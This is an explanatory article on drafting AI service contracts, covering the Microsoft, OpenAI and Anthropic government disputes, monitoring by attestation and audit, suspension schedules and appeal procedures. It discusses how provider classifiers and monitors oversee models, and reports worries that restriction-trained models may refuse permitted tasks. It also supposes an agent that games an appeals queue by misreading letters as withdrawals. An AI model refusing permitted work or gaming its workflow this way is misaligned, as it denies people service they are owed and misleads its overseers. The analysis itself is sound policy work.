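Microsoft enforced its purpose limit without reading any content, but only after somebody else had found the problem. A provider can tell from a storage bill that a customer keeps an enormous archive, but not whose voices are on the recordings. Without the newspaper's sources, Microsoft would have had little reason to look at the ministry's bill, and the ministry might have gone on using the service for years.

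Stopping the service also didn't necessarily stop the use. Microsoft refers to press reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud. A provider can end its own part in a misuse, but that may change nothing for the people on the recordings.

Microsoft limited the disruption by disabling only specified services and keeping others running, including its work protecting Israel's networks from attack. It also gave the ministry a chance to show that its use had complied with the terms.

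After the investigation, Microsoft listed five changes:

- stricter review of national security contracts before it signs them;
- a closer look at how it manages employees' security clearances in certain countries outside the US;
- periodic review of its use policies as projects and circumstances change;
- more guidance for employees on what the policies allow;
- a channel through which employees can report concerns, anonymously if they wish.

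These changes should help Microsoft ask better questions before a contract begins and hear sooner from its own staff, but none lets it see customers' content. The change on clearances may matter more than it appears to, because an employee who works on a customer's secret project might learn of a breach and be forbidden by law to tell her employer.

### OpenAI and the provider's own filters

OpenAI chose to keep more control. On 27 February 2026 it agreed to supply models for the US Department of War's classified networks, and it published parts of the contract the next day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines that guide its work for the department: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system.

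Several safeguards are supposed to enforce these limits. The models run only in the cloud, behind a "safety stack" of filters and monitoring that OpenAI operates. The stack includes classifiers that OpenAI can run and update, and OpenAI expects to use them to verify independently that nobody violates the limits. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government use the system, and cleared safety researchers are also involved. OpenAI can terminate the contract if the department breaks it.

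The published wording is looser than the red lines:

| Wording | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The department may use the system "for all lawful purposes" | Unlawful uses | Harmful uses that no law has addressed yet |
| No independent direction of autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" | Decisions that existing rules reserve for people | Decisions for which no rule requires a person |
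| No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information | Monitoring without any limits | Monitoring within limits, however wide |
| Added on 2 March: the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals" | Deliberate tracking, including with personal data bought from companies | Surveillance that happens as a by-product of another task |

The addition came three days after the agreement. It closed a gap, because location data that an agency buys from a broker may not count as "private information" and may be lawful to buy. OpenAI also said the department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement.

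The main doubt about "all lawful purposes" is that the customer can influence what is lawful. The department writes its own policies, so it could drop a requirement for human control and narrow the restriction on weapons. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies as they exist today. The published clauses give a date for the weapons directive, 25 January 2023, but none for "law, regulation, or Department policy", so a lawyer for the department could argue that the phrase means whatever policy is in force at the time. A drafter who wants to freeze a standard should attach its text to the contract.

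Cloud-only deployment is a firmer limit because it doesn't depend on how a sentence is interpreted. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on the device. That seems right for a drone that has to keep flying when an enemy jams its radio, but it is less convincing for a weapon with a working data link, which could act on a target list drawn up by a model in a data centre. In that case, the classifiers would have to recognise the task from the request, and any such classifier makes some errors.

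Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, reportedly called the safety layer "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. His company had just lost the department as a customer, so he was not a neutral judge. But outsiders can't check whether he was right, because they can't observe how often the classifiers block requests on a classified network or whether OpenAI's cleared staff can report what they see there.

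### Anthropic and two restrictions without a switch

Since 2025, Anthropic had supplied the same department with Claude Gov, a version of its Claude models for national security work, through other companies' platforms. The facts come mostly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out what neither side disputed.

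Although Claude Gov ran on partners' platforms, Anthropic's position was close to the one described in the air-gapped row of the table. It couldn't see the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the department had it. A monitor gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores and the monitor couldn't intervene. The usage policy had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and Lin called it "a purely contractual limit".

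The department did not object to those bans at first. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked for a contract covering "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every department contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language. A supplier can therefore no longer expect to write its own purpose limit into such a contract, except as a supplement to that clause.

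Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. It considered Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare. On surveillance, Amodei argued that existing law was not written to address what AI makes possible. That is also the best argument against relying on "lawful" as the test. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth told the military's contractors to stop doing business with the company. In early March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes.

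Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, made the case for the designation. He argued in a memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that its terms amounted to an "operational veto". He later added that Anthropic's leaders had said in a meeting that the department would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to a red line.

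NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* quotes Amodei's reply that the exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". But if Michael's account of the meeting is accurate, the telephone call would have blurred that distinction. A customer can plan around a general ban on one kind of use, but an exception that depends on someone answering the phone involves the provider in the decision, even if the provider only meant to help. Exceptions should be put in writing before anyone needs them, with an end date.

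### Two courts and two statutes

On 27 August, Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could access deployed models, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it didn't trust the company. Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a hearing beforehand. She also found no supply chain risk under that statute, which concerns covert sabotage, because Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

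Four weeks later, on 25 September, the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges said they had no quarrel with the conclusions of the California case, which concerned a different rule. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains how the wording of the two statutes differs, and MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* covers the constitutional claims:

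| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person may do | Sabotage, add unwanted functions maliciously, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, add unwanted functions maliciously, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Anthropic's restrictions | Open insistence on contract terms isn't sabotage | Training restrictions into Claude manipulates its design, whatever the motive |
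| Free speech | The government punished the company for its criticism | The department excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term |
| Fair procedure | Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to reply first | Prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision were enough |

The department may therefore keep Claude out of its systems and out of its contractors' work for it, but the rest of the government can still use Claude.

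The majority relied heavily on Anthropic's role in training the model. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so a defence system running on Claude might "fail to engage". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his fear of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates to it.

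Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries. She warned that, on the majority's reading, a US contractor that openly builds safety restrictions into its product must accept the Secretary's demands or risk being labelled a threat to national security.

Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, CNA reports in *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The government opposed the request on 18 November because it saw no legal question of broad importance, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive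 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed three major pro-executive panel rulings since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, so a drafter should treat the question as open.

### Is a provider's restriction an operational risk?

One of the government's arguments holds whatever Anthropic's motives are. A customer can't test every request in advance. A model that has learned to refuse one kind of task may also refuse a permitted task that looks similar, and the customer may have nobody to call when the need is most urgent. The grant office could have the same problem. A model trained to avoid immigration enforcement might refuse to read a refugee's residence permit, which the office needs to check who is applying.

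The facts of the case support the argument less well. The clearest refusals in Lin's account involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Claude Gov was a separate set of models. The department and its cloud suppliers tested each new model before use, and a deployed model couldn't change on its own. To update it, Anthropic had to train a new model, which the department could refuse to install.

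OpenAI's agreement makes the argument look even weaker. OpenAI runs its own filters on the department's requests and can change them, so it seems better placed to interrupt an operation than Anthropic was. Yet the department signed with OpenAI on the day it broke with Anthropic. A defender of the decision could reasonably answer that OpenAI had accepted "all lawful purposes" and so had less reason to block anything the department considered authorised, but that answer concerns trust in the supplier more than technical power over the system.

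A customer with this worry has several options short of banning the supplier. It can ask the provider to list the restrictions trained into the model. It can test each new version on the tasks it depends on before that version goes live. The grant office, for example, might test it on 100 letters from refugees. The customer can keep the previous version installed until the new one has passed. For work that can't wait, it can keep a second system or a person ready.

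Companies further down the supply chain should prepare too. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that federal contractors who rely on Anthropic's models now face legal risk and disruption, although they were not involved in the dispute. The grant office's provider may well build its agent on another company's model. The office should ask which model it uses and how long switching to another would take.

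### Letting the provider see less

Most customers and providers disagree about less than the Pentagon and Anthropic did. If they agree on the purpose limit and worry only about each other's conduct, they can look for an arrangement that gives the provider partial visibility.

The least intrusive option is a monthly set of counts. Suppose the grant office tells the provider how many times files were opened, without names or contents. With 1,000 applications and about 20 requests for data each, the normal count is around 20,000. If the fraud unit pulled 1,000 bank statements, the count would rise to 21,000, but a busy month could easily have the same effect, so the total is a poor signal of misuse. A much better signal is the number of files opened after their case had closed, which should be close to zero. Drafters should look for counts like this that stay low under honest use.

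Counts can reveal who an applicant is. If the report lists applications by nationality and one row contains a single person, the provider may be able to work out who it is. The usual remedy is to leave out any number below, say, ten, but then a fraud unit that opened nine files a month would never appear in the report. Counts of staff actions, such as exports, reveal less about applicants, so the report can safely include them in full.

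An independent auditor can look at what the counts only hint at. The auditor reads a sample of requests under a duty of confidentiality and tells the provider whether the office kept to the purpose limit, without passing on any file. Say she reads 300 of the month's 20,000 requests at random:

| Off-purpose requests among the 20,000 | Chance that her sample contains at least one |
|---|---|
| 200 | 95% |
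| 20 | 26% |

Random samples will find a recurring problem but often miss an isolated one, so the auditor should also read every export and every request about a closed case.

The Microsoft case shows that an auditor needs access as well as independence. Covington was an outside firm, but it had no more access to the ministry's content than Microsoft, its client, did. The customer has to agree to the auditor's access when it signs the contract, because it will have a strong reason to refuse once someone has accused it of mass surveillance. For a classified system, the auditor would also need a clearance, which usually comes from the government being audited.

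### Attestation and licences that expire

Counts and audits both assume that the gateway records what happened. If the office can rewrite the gateway's software, it can also make the gateway leave things out. Attestation, which is cryptographic evidence of which software is running on a machine, addresses this problem. At the grant office it could work as follows:

1. When the gateway starts, the machine's processor computes a hash of the software and of the rules file.
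2. The provider sends a random number, so that the machine can't answer with an old report.
3. The processor signs the two hashes and the random number with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
4. The provider checks the signature and compares the hashes with the versions that both parties approved.

If the new manager deleted the rule against exports, the hash of the rules file would change. The provider would then know the rules had changed without seeing any applications. The method also works for an air-gapped system, since someone can carry the signed report out and it contains nothing about applicants.

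The provider can enforce the check by supplying the model in encrypted form and giving the key only to a machine with the right hashes. If the key expires after seven days and the machine renews it daily, the provider can stop the system by refusing to renew it, though the agent will keep working for another six to seven days. A key that expired sooner would let the provider stop the system faster, but a brief fault at the provider could then halt the grants. A week seems about right for this office, while a hospital or an army would want much longer.

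Attestation proves only what software a particular machine runs. An official can still photograph a bank statement, and the fraud unit could run another company's model on a second computer that the signed report doesn't cover. The parties also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and an attacker with physical access to the machine may be able to defeat the protection.

Claude Gov's monitor was already close to such an arrangement. It scored prompts inside the department's systems, where Anthropic couldn't read the results. The two sides could have agreed on an attested monitor that released one figure a month, the number of prompts that scored high for domestic surveillance. This would have given Anthropic some evidence of compliance without letting it interrupt anything. But the department might have considered even that number secret. It had also rejected the restriction itself, and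 a way to check compliance wouldn't have resolved that disagreement.

### A neutral operator

The office and the provider could instead have a third company operate the system. This operator runs the gateway, holds the keys and reads requests where the contract allows it. The provider hears only about confirmed breaches and can't cut off the service over an unpaid bill. The office can't quietly change the rules, because the operator accepts a new version only with both parties' signatures.

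The contract has to make the operator neutral. If the office alone pays the operator and can dismiss it, the operator will tend to overlook the office's breaches. The office and the provider should both pay, and neither should be able to end the arrangement alone. The contract should also balance the operator's liability, because an operator that must pay for every wrongful shutdown, but not for misuse it fails to stop, will hardly ever shut anything down.

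A commercial operator may cost more than it is worth for a scheme that pays out 60,000 euros a month. The city's IT department could hold the keys cheaply, but it answers to the same mayor as the fraud unit. A neighbouring city's IT department might hold them if this city did the same in return.

The Pentagon dispute also shows how an intermediary can cause trouble when nobody has defined its role. Michael's evidence against Anthropic included a conversation between an Anthropic executive and a software company that supported the department's operations, in which the executive reportedly questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Before the government took any action against Anthropic, Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to the use, but Michael still treated the question as a sign of hostility in his memo of 2 March. The contract should specify what a provider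 may ask the operator and what the operator may answer.

A neutral operator probably wouldn't have satisfied the department. The operator would still be an outsider with the power to block requests, and Hegseth objected to any such veto. If the D.C. Circuit's reading stands, the statute covers manipulation by "any person", which could presumably include an operator that filters requests.

### Notice before a suspension

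Even a justified suspension can hurt people who did nothing wrong. If the provider shuts off the agent because of the fraud unit's conduct, 1,000 applicants lose their place in the queue, while the unit loses only a convenience. Advance notice of a suspension gives the office time to correct a mistake or bring in more officials.

A contract could borrow a procedure from Lin's ruling, although the ruling concerns what a government owes a company. Unless the matter is urgent, the party that intends to act gives notice, discloses the evidence it can share, and lets the other side answer in writing. The provider would have to do the same for the office before suspending the agent, and the office would still need a way to challenge the suspension afterwards.

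Notice also warns the guilty. An office that has ten days before a suspension can spend them copying every file to another system. The remedy is to stop different functions at different speeds, with exports first. Here is a schedule that the grant office and its provider could agree on:

| Event | Who may act | What stops | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gateway sees an export to a recipient outside the approved list | Operator, or the gateway itself | Exports | At once |
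| More than ten files opened in a month after their case closed | Auditor | Nothing, while she reads the requests | Report within 5 working days |
| The auditor confirms fraud scoring | Provider | New applications to the agent. It finishes the open ones. | After 10 working days' notice |
| Someone has stolen the agent's credentials | Office, provider or operator | Everything the agent does | At once |
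| The office hasn't paid the provider | Provider | The whole service | After 60 days' notice |

In the fourth row, anyone may stop the agent, because a needless halt of a few hours does less harm than a thief with access to the payment tool. Restarting it should require approval from both the office and the provider.

The parties should rehearse each stop before they need it. A drill might reveal that blocking exports also blocks the letters telling applicants how to appeal, because both go out through the same mailing tool.

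## Writing the right of appeal

If the agent misreads an applicant's payslip, she may learn of the mistake only when she receives a letter refusing her the grant. Every rule at the gateway may have worked, because the gateway tested the figure the agent misread. A right of appeal lets her give the correct figure to someone with the power to change the result.

Other people need appeals too. An official may have a good reason for an export that the system blocked, and a provider accused of breaking the contract may dispute the evidence. A single clause headed "Appeals" would serve at least one of these people badly, because they need different reviewers and different arrangements while they wait:

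| Who appeals | Against what | Who decides | In the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| An affected person | A refusal, or a grant smaller than requested | An official who had no part in the decision | The office sets the disputed money aside. |
| A user or the deployer | A blocked action, or a suspended account or agent | Someone other than whoever imposed the block | Blocks on exports stay in place. A suspended agent may finish its open applications, unless someone has stolen its credentials. |
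| The office or the provider | A finding that it broke the contract | An arbitrator or a court | Penalties wait, but blocks on exports continue. |

The contract should also keep the three separate. If the provider suspends the agent and the office contests the suspension for two months, an applicant who appeals must still get an answer within 10 working days.

### The legal minimum

The office and its provider can give applicants more rights than the law does, but they can't bargain away the rights that statutes grant. These are the main ones in the EU, with Colorado as an American comparison:

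| Law | What a person gets | Date |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Protection from significant decisions that software makes alone, with exceptions. If the exception is a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give her view and contest the decision. | Since May 2018 |
| Digital Services Act (DSA), Article 17 | Reasons when a hosting service removes content or suspends an account, including the facts, the rule and any use of automation | Since February 2024 |
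| DSA, Article 20 | A free complaint to the online platform for at least six months. Qualified staff must supervise the answer, and software can't decide alone. | Since February 2024 |
| DSA, Article 21 | Review by a certified outside body, normally within 90 days. Its decision doesn't bind the platform. | Since February 2024 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the role that a high-risk AI system played in a decision, and of the decision's main elements | Originally August 2026, now open to argument |
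| Colorado's automated decision-making law | A form of human review after an adverse decision | Due on 1 January 2027 |

Article 22 of the GDPR may apply to the grant office even though an official decides every refusal. When an applicant asks for 450 euros and the agent approves 200, software alone has refused the other 250. The exception for decisions authorised by national law might cover this, provided that law contains suitable safeguards. If officials sign whatever refusal the agent proposes, a court could also treat the proposal as the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

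The AI Act classifies systems that assess eligibility for public benefits as high-risk. A 2026 amendment, part of the EU's Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for such systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86, which grants the right to an explanation, is outside the chapter containing those duties, so lawyers can argue about whether that right was postponed too. The office would gain little by waiting, because an applicant can't write a useful appeal without an explanation.

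The DSA is the most detailed model for a private appeals clause, though it doesn't cover grants. Its reach over AI companies is unsettled. PYMNTS reports that a European Commission spokesman, asked about ChatGPT, said such services need "case-by-case" review. Colorado's legislators passed a broader AI act with a right of appeal in 2024, then postponed it and finally replaced it, so a company operating there should check the text again before launch.

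### A notice someone can answer

A letter that says only "you do not meet the criteria" leaves the applicant guessing which paper to send. Software can fill in most of a better notice from the log, provided the log holds the facts behind the decision:

```json
{
  "decision": "4711-D1",
  "outcome": "refused",
  "rule": "R08",
  "rule_version": "2026-03-01",
  "facts": [
    {"name": "monthly_income_eur", "value": 1450,
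     "source": "February payslip"},
    {"name": "monthly_rent_eur", "value": 620,
     "source": "lease"}
  ],
  "agent_role": "read the documents, proposed a refusal",
  "decided_by": "official_17",
  "reason": "<written by the official>",
  "received": "2026-03-10",
  "appeal_until": "2026-04-09"
}
```

An applicant who reads "1450" can reply that February's pay included a one-off bonus. A debt adviser can use the rule's identifier and version to find the right text. The official has to write the reason herself, because one generated afterwards by a model might not describe how she reached her decision.

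The notice shouldn't list every sign the forgery check looks for, because the next forger would avoid them. The office can state which document it doubted and why that document matters, and let the reviewer see the rest.

### The appeal as a list of states

Ye and Tan's Agent Contract has no way back once it reaches an end state. The grant office's appeal needs one, and an engineer can write it as a table of states and the events that move a case between them:

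| State | Event | Next state | What the software does |
|---|---|---|---|
| `decided` | The applicant receives the notice | `appealable` | Starts the 30 days |
| `appealable` | An appeal arrives in time | `filed` | Confirms receipt, starts the 10 working days, reserves the disputed sum |
| `appealable` | The 30 days end | `lapsed` | Keeps the file and the log |
| `lapsed` | A late appeal arrives | `late` | Asks an official whether to accept it |
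| `late` | The official accepts it | `filed` | The same as for an appeal in time |
| `late` | The official declines it | `lapsed` | Sends the official's reasons |
| `filed` | A reviewer takes the case | `under_review` | Checks that the reviewer didn't make the decision |
| `filed` or `under_review` | The applicant withdraws | `withdrawn` | Releases the reserved sum |
| `under_review` | The reviewer confirms the decision | `upheld` | Sends reasons and explains how to go to court |
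| `under_review` | The reviewer changes the decision, wholly or partly | `reversed` | Opens a task for each consequence to undo |
| `upheld` | A court overturns the decision | `reversed` | Opens the same tasks |
| `reversed` | Staff complete every task | `closed` | Records the date |

The software marks an appeal as overdue with a flag rather than a separate state, because an appeal can be overdue whether or not it has a reviewer. When the tenth working day ends, the software sets the flag, alerts the head of the office and logs a breach. The deadline doesn't move while a reviewer waits for a document. Otherwise the office could extend it by a week at any time by requesting another payslip.

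A program can list every path through this table and check each one for traps. No path leads from `filed` to `upheld` unless a reviewer decides, so an appeal can't fail because a timer ran out. A reversed decision also isn't finished until someone has paid the money. But the table can't prevent false events. If the agent could trigger "the applicant withdraws", it might clear the queue of appeals by misreading letters as withdrawals, so only a withdrawal message that the applicant has confirmed should count.

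### While the appeal is pending

Lawyers often ask for suspensive effect, which means that a decision doesn't take effect until the appeal is over. It does nothing for someone whom the office has refused a grant. Suspending the refusal leaves her where she was, without the rent money. It helps when a decision takes something away, for example when the office demands back a grant of 480 euros that it now considers a mistake. The software should therefore treat the two differently:

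```python
if appeal.state in ["filed", "under_review"]:
    if decision.type == "repayment_demand":
        hold_collection()
    if decision.type in ["refusal", "reduced_grant"]:
        reserve(decision.requested - decision.granted)
```

The office reserves 250 euros for the applicant who asked for 450 and got 200. Otherwise, the budget could run out before she wins her appeal. If 30 people a month appealed and each had been refused 500 euros, the office would have to hold back 15,000 euros, at least until their appeals ended. An applicant who faces eviction in four days can't wait for an appeal to end, so the reviewer should be able to pay part of the grant at once.

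Appeals against blocks need the opposite default, with the block staying in place until the appeal is decided. If an appeal released the files from a blocked export, the fraud unit could get 1,000 bank statements just by filing one. To keep the delay short, the office could have a second official review a blocked export within one working day. Speed matters because most flags can be wrong when misuse is rare. The contract could also name an outside adjudicator to decide appeals against a suspension of the whole agent within five working days.

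### What a reviewer has to bring

Software can keep a case away from the person who decided it:

```python
eligible = [o for o in officials
            if o not in case.people_involved
            and o.manager not in case.people_involved]

if not eligible:
    refer("neighbouring_city")
```

This check only compares names, and a reviewer with a different name may still not be independent. Suppose the office has two officials who review each other's refusals. Each knows that a harsh review may bring one in return. If both also want promotion from a manager who worries about the budget, neither has much reason to reverse a refusal. No rule in a policy engine can change those incentives, but the contract can require that someone outside the housing office appoint the reviewer for a fixed term, and that a reversal never count against either official in an appraisal.

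Nor can software supply the reviewer's judgement, any more than it can confirm that she read the file.

Research on whether people correct automated decisions has had mixed results. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a risk score helped staff decide which calls to investigate. A technical fault had produced wrong scores for some calls. Staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had information besides the score, including what the caller had told them.

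Green (2022) is much more pessimistic in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He surveyed 41 such policies and concluded from the evidence that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies require. He argues that the policies also lend legitimacy to faulty systems and let agencies and vendors shift blame to the people overseeing them.

A set of Dutch experiments suggests a danger that people will follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about the group concerned. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports this effect in one experiment, but no general tendency to trust an algorithm's advice more than a human expert's. The effect didn't appear among civil servants, but the researchers tested them shortly after a national scandal over childcare benefits, when officials may have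 been unusually careful.

None of these studies tested appeals, where the applicant adds a complaint and perhaps new evidence. But the Allegheny result suggests that reviewers do better when they have information the system lacked. The grant office's reviewer should be able to phone the applicant and open the original documents, and she should write down her own view before she sees the agent's proposal. The office can also test its reviewers by putting 20 old files, each with a deliberate error, into their queue. If they catch only 8, the appeal gives applicants much less than the contract promises.

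### Undoing the consequences

Paying the grant may be only part of a reversal. If the office told a landlord or another agency about the refusal, it has to send them the correction. If the refusal caused a late-rent fee, the contract should specify whether the office covers it. Software can't undo an eviction, but it can list everyone the log shows received the original decision and keep the case in `reversed` until each has the new one.

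One successful appeal may also show that other decisions are wrong. Suppose the agent misreads one employer's payslips, taking the yearly total for the monthly wage. The first person to appeal gets her money, but her colleagues, who trusted the letter, get nothing. The log records the rule, the facts and their sources, so the office can find every refusal that relied on the same kind of payslip and reopen it without waiting for an appeal.

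### Why 40 percent isn't the error rate

Suppose the office refuses 200 applications in a month. Of those applicants, 30 appeal, and the reviewer reverses 12 refusals. That is 40 percent of the appeals, but a newspaper might report that the office gets 40 percent of all its refusals wrong, which would be 80 people.

The 30 aren't a random selection. People are more likely to appeal when they can see an obvious mistake, such as someone else's income on the notice. This pushes the figure up. Other people have strong cases and never appeal because they are ill, can't read the letter or have given up on the office. Nobody can tell from the appeals alone how many there are:

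```
Refusals nobody appealed:     200 − 30 = 170
If all 170 were right:        12 / 200 = 6% wrong
If all 170 were wrong:        (12 + 170) / 200 = 91% wrong
```

Even this range assumes that the reviewer decided all 30 appeals correctly.

To narrow it, the office can audit a random sample of the 170. Say it draws 50 files, and an official who doesn't know the outcome decides each one afresh. To keep her from guessing that every file is a refusal, the office mixes in some approvals. If she would have granted 5 of the 50, the estimate is:

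```
Wrong among the 170:    5 / 50 × 170 = 17
Wrong among all 200:    12 + 17 = 29, or 14.5%
```

With only 50 files, the true number among the 170 could plausibly be from 8 to 34, so the overall rate is probably between 10 and 23 percent. Repeating the audit every month would narrow that range if the agent and the rules stay the same. The office should also have someone recheck a few of the 18 refusals that the reviewer upheld, because any mistakes she made count too. It should also pay the five people whose files the audit found, even though they never appealed.

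The reversal rate is a poor target for the office because a fall from 40 to 10 percent could result from better decisions, a more timid reviewer, or a letter so discouraging that only people with hopeless cases appeal. The office can use the audit to distinguish between these causes.

### How often platforms and AI companies reverse themselves

Published reversal rates have the same weakness. The European Commission reports that since the DSA took effect, users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions internally and platforms have reversed 30 percent of them. In the first half of 2025, 99 percent of moderation decisions enforced the platforms' own terms, so these disputes resemble appeals under a contract more than arguments about illegal content.

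Outside bodies handle far fewer disputes. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that they reviewed more than 1,800 cases. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, ruled against Facebook, Instagram, TikTok or YouTube in more than three-quarters of its decisions between November 2024 and August 2025, according to TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*. That share includes cases users won by default because the platform never sent the disputed content, so it overstates how often a reviewer examined a platform's decision and disagreed.

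The problem has continued. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers April 2025 to March 2026, says that platforms are unable or unwilling to provide the content in the vast majority of account suspensions. An outside reviewer without the file can only guess or rule by default. The grant office's contract should therefore require the office to send the file to any outside reviewer within, say, three working days, and let the applicant win if it fails to do so.

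Among AI companies, Anthropic (2026) publishes how many accounts it bans for breaking its terms and how many of those bans it reverses. Earlier editions of the same page, from Anthropic (2025) and from Anthropic (2026) in January, supply the first two rows. The last column is calculated from the published figures:

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
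| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9 |
| July–December 2025 | 1,450,000 | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11,400,000 | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6 |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and reversals rose about 25-fold. The company's detection may have caught more innocent users as it expanded, or the company may have reviewed appeals more generously. The counts don't show which, or how many of the 11 million people who didn't appeal had a good case. Many of them may have been spammers who opened new accounts instead, so the true error rate could be far below 10.6 percent. A random audit of bans would measure the error rate, and the office should ask any provider for one before relying on its account system, because a mistaken ban could stop the grant agent.

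OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* invites users to appeal by email or through customer support. The company promises to reverse its action if an appeal succeeds, but says only that it "may reassess". A deployer should negotiate to replace "may" with "must" and to add a deadline.

### Attaching a forum to an agent's transaction

Appeals about breach usually end before an arbitrator or a court, where the two sides first have to agree on which terms applied. An agent that makes a thousand small purchases may leave no record of those terms. In June 2026 the American Arbitration Association (AAA) and the technology company Integra Ledger launched the Legal Context Protocol (LCP) to provide that record. The AAA's *AAA® and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce* (2026) names Google, IBM and Circle among the founding contributors.

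The core is very small. In the preview draft of the specification, Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard* asks a seller to put a file called `legal-context.json` at a fixed place on its website. The file has one required field, the address of the seller's terms, and the terms have to be a document that the agent can download and keep. Everything else is optional, including the forum for disputes. Legal Context Protocol's *Level 4* shows how to attach one. For the seller from whom the grant agent buys translations, the file might look like this:

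```json
{
  "terms": "<address of the terms document>",
  "atrHash": "<hash of the terms document>",
  "acceptanceRequired": true,
  "disputeResolution": {
    "method": "AAA Commercial Arbitration Rules",
    "jurisdiction": "New York, USA",
    "contact": "<where to file a dispute>",
    "clauseId": "<hash of the arbitration clause>",
    "source": "<address of the clause>"
  }
}
```

As in Grigg's Ricardian contract, the hashes keep the seller from quietly rewriting the terms later. Four Pillars, a research firm that covers blockchains, describes the sequence at the moment of purchase:

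1. The seller's payment request includes the hash of its terms.
2. The agent downloads the terms, computes the hash itself and stops if the two differ.
3. It saves a copy and, if the seller requires it, signs the hash.
4. It pays and gets a receipt with the same hash.

Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix E* sets out what each optional layer adds in law:

| Level | What the seller adds | What the record helps to prove | What stays open |
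|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The address of the terms | The buyer could find the terms | Which version applied, and whether an agent's purchase binds its owner |
| 2 | A hash | The exact wording | Whether the buyer expressly agreed |
| 3 | A signed acceptance | A certain key accepted that wording at a certain time | Whether the agent had authority to accept |
| 4 | The forum, the governing law and contacts | Where the parties agreed to take a dispute | Whether a court will enforce that choice |

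According to the appendix, there is no binding authority on whether an agent's purchase at the lowest level counts as its owner's acceptance. Consumer law can also override terms even when the record proves them perfectly.

LCP doesn't check whether the terms are sensible. If a translation for 40 euros is useless, the office in this example would have to pursue its claim under New York arbitration rules. The agent should check the forum before it pays, and a rule at the office's gateway could refer any seller with a distant forum to an official. The draft recommends that software ignore fields it doesn't recognise, so an agent built for the simplest level could skip the arbitration clause and buy anyway, much as Internet Explorer accepted privacy tokens it couldn't read.

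Reports differ on whether LCP can stop a purchase. According to PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026), it halts expensive or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them. But the American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* describes it as an audit trail that doesn't block or slow a deal. The draft's "Buyer Policy", which encodes what the agent may accept, may be the source of the confusion.

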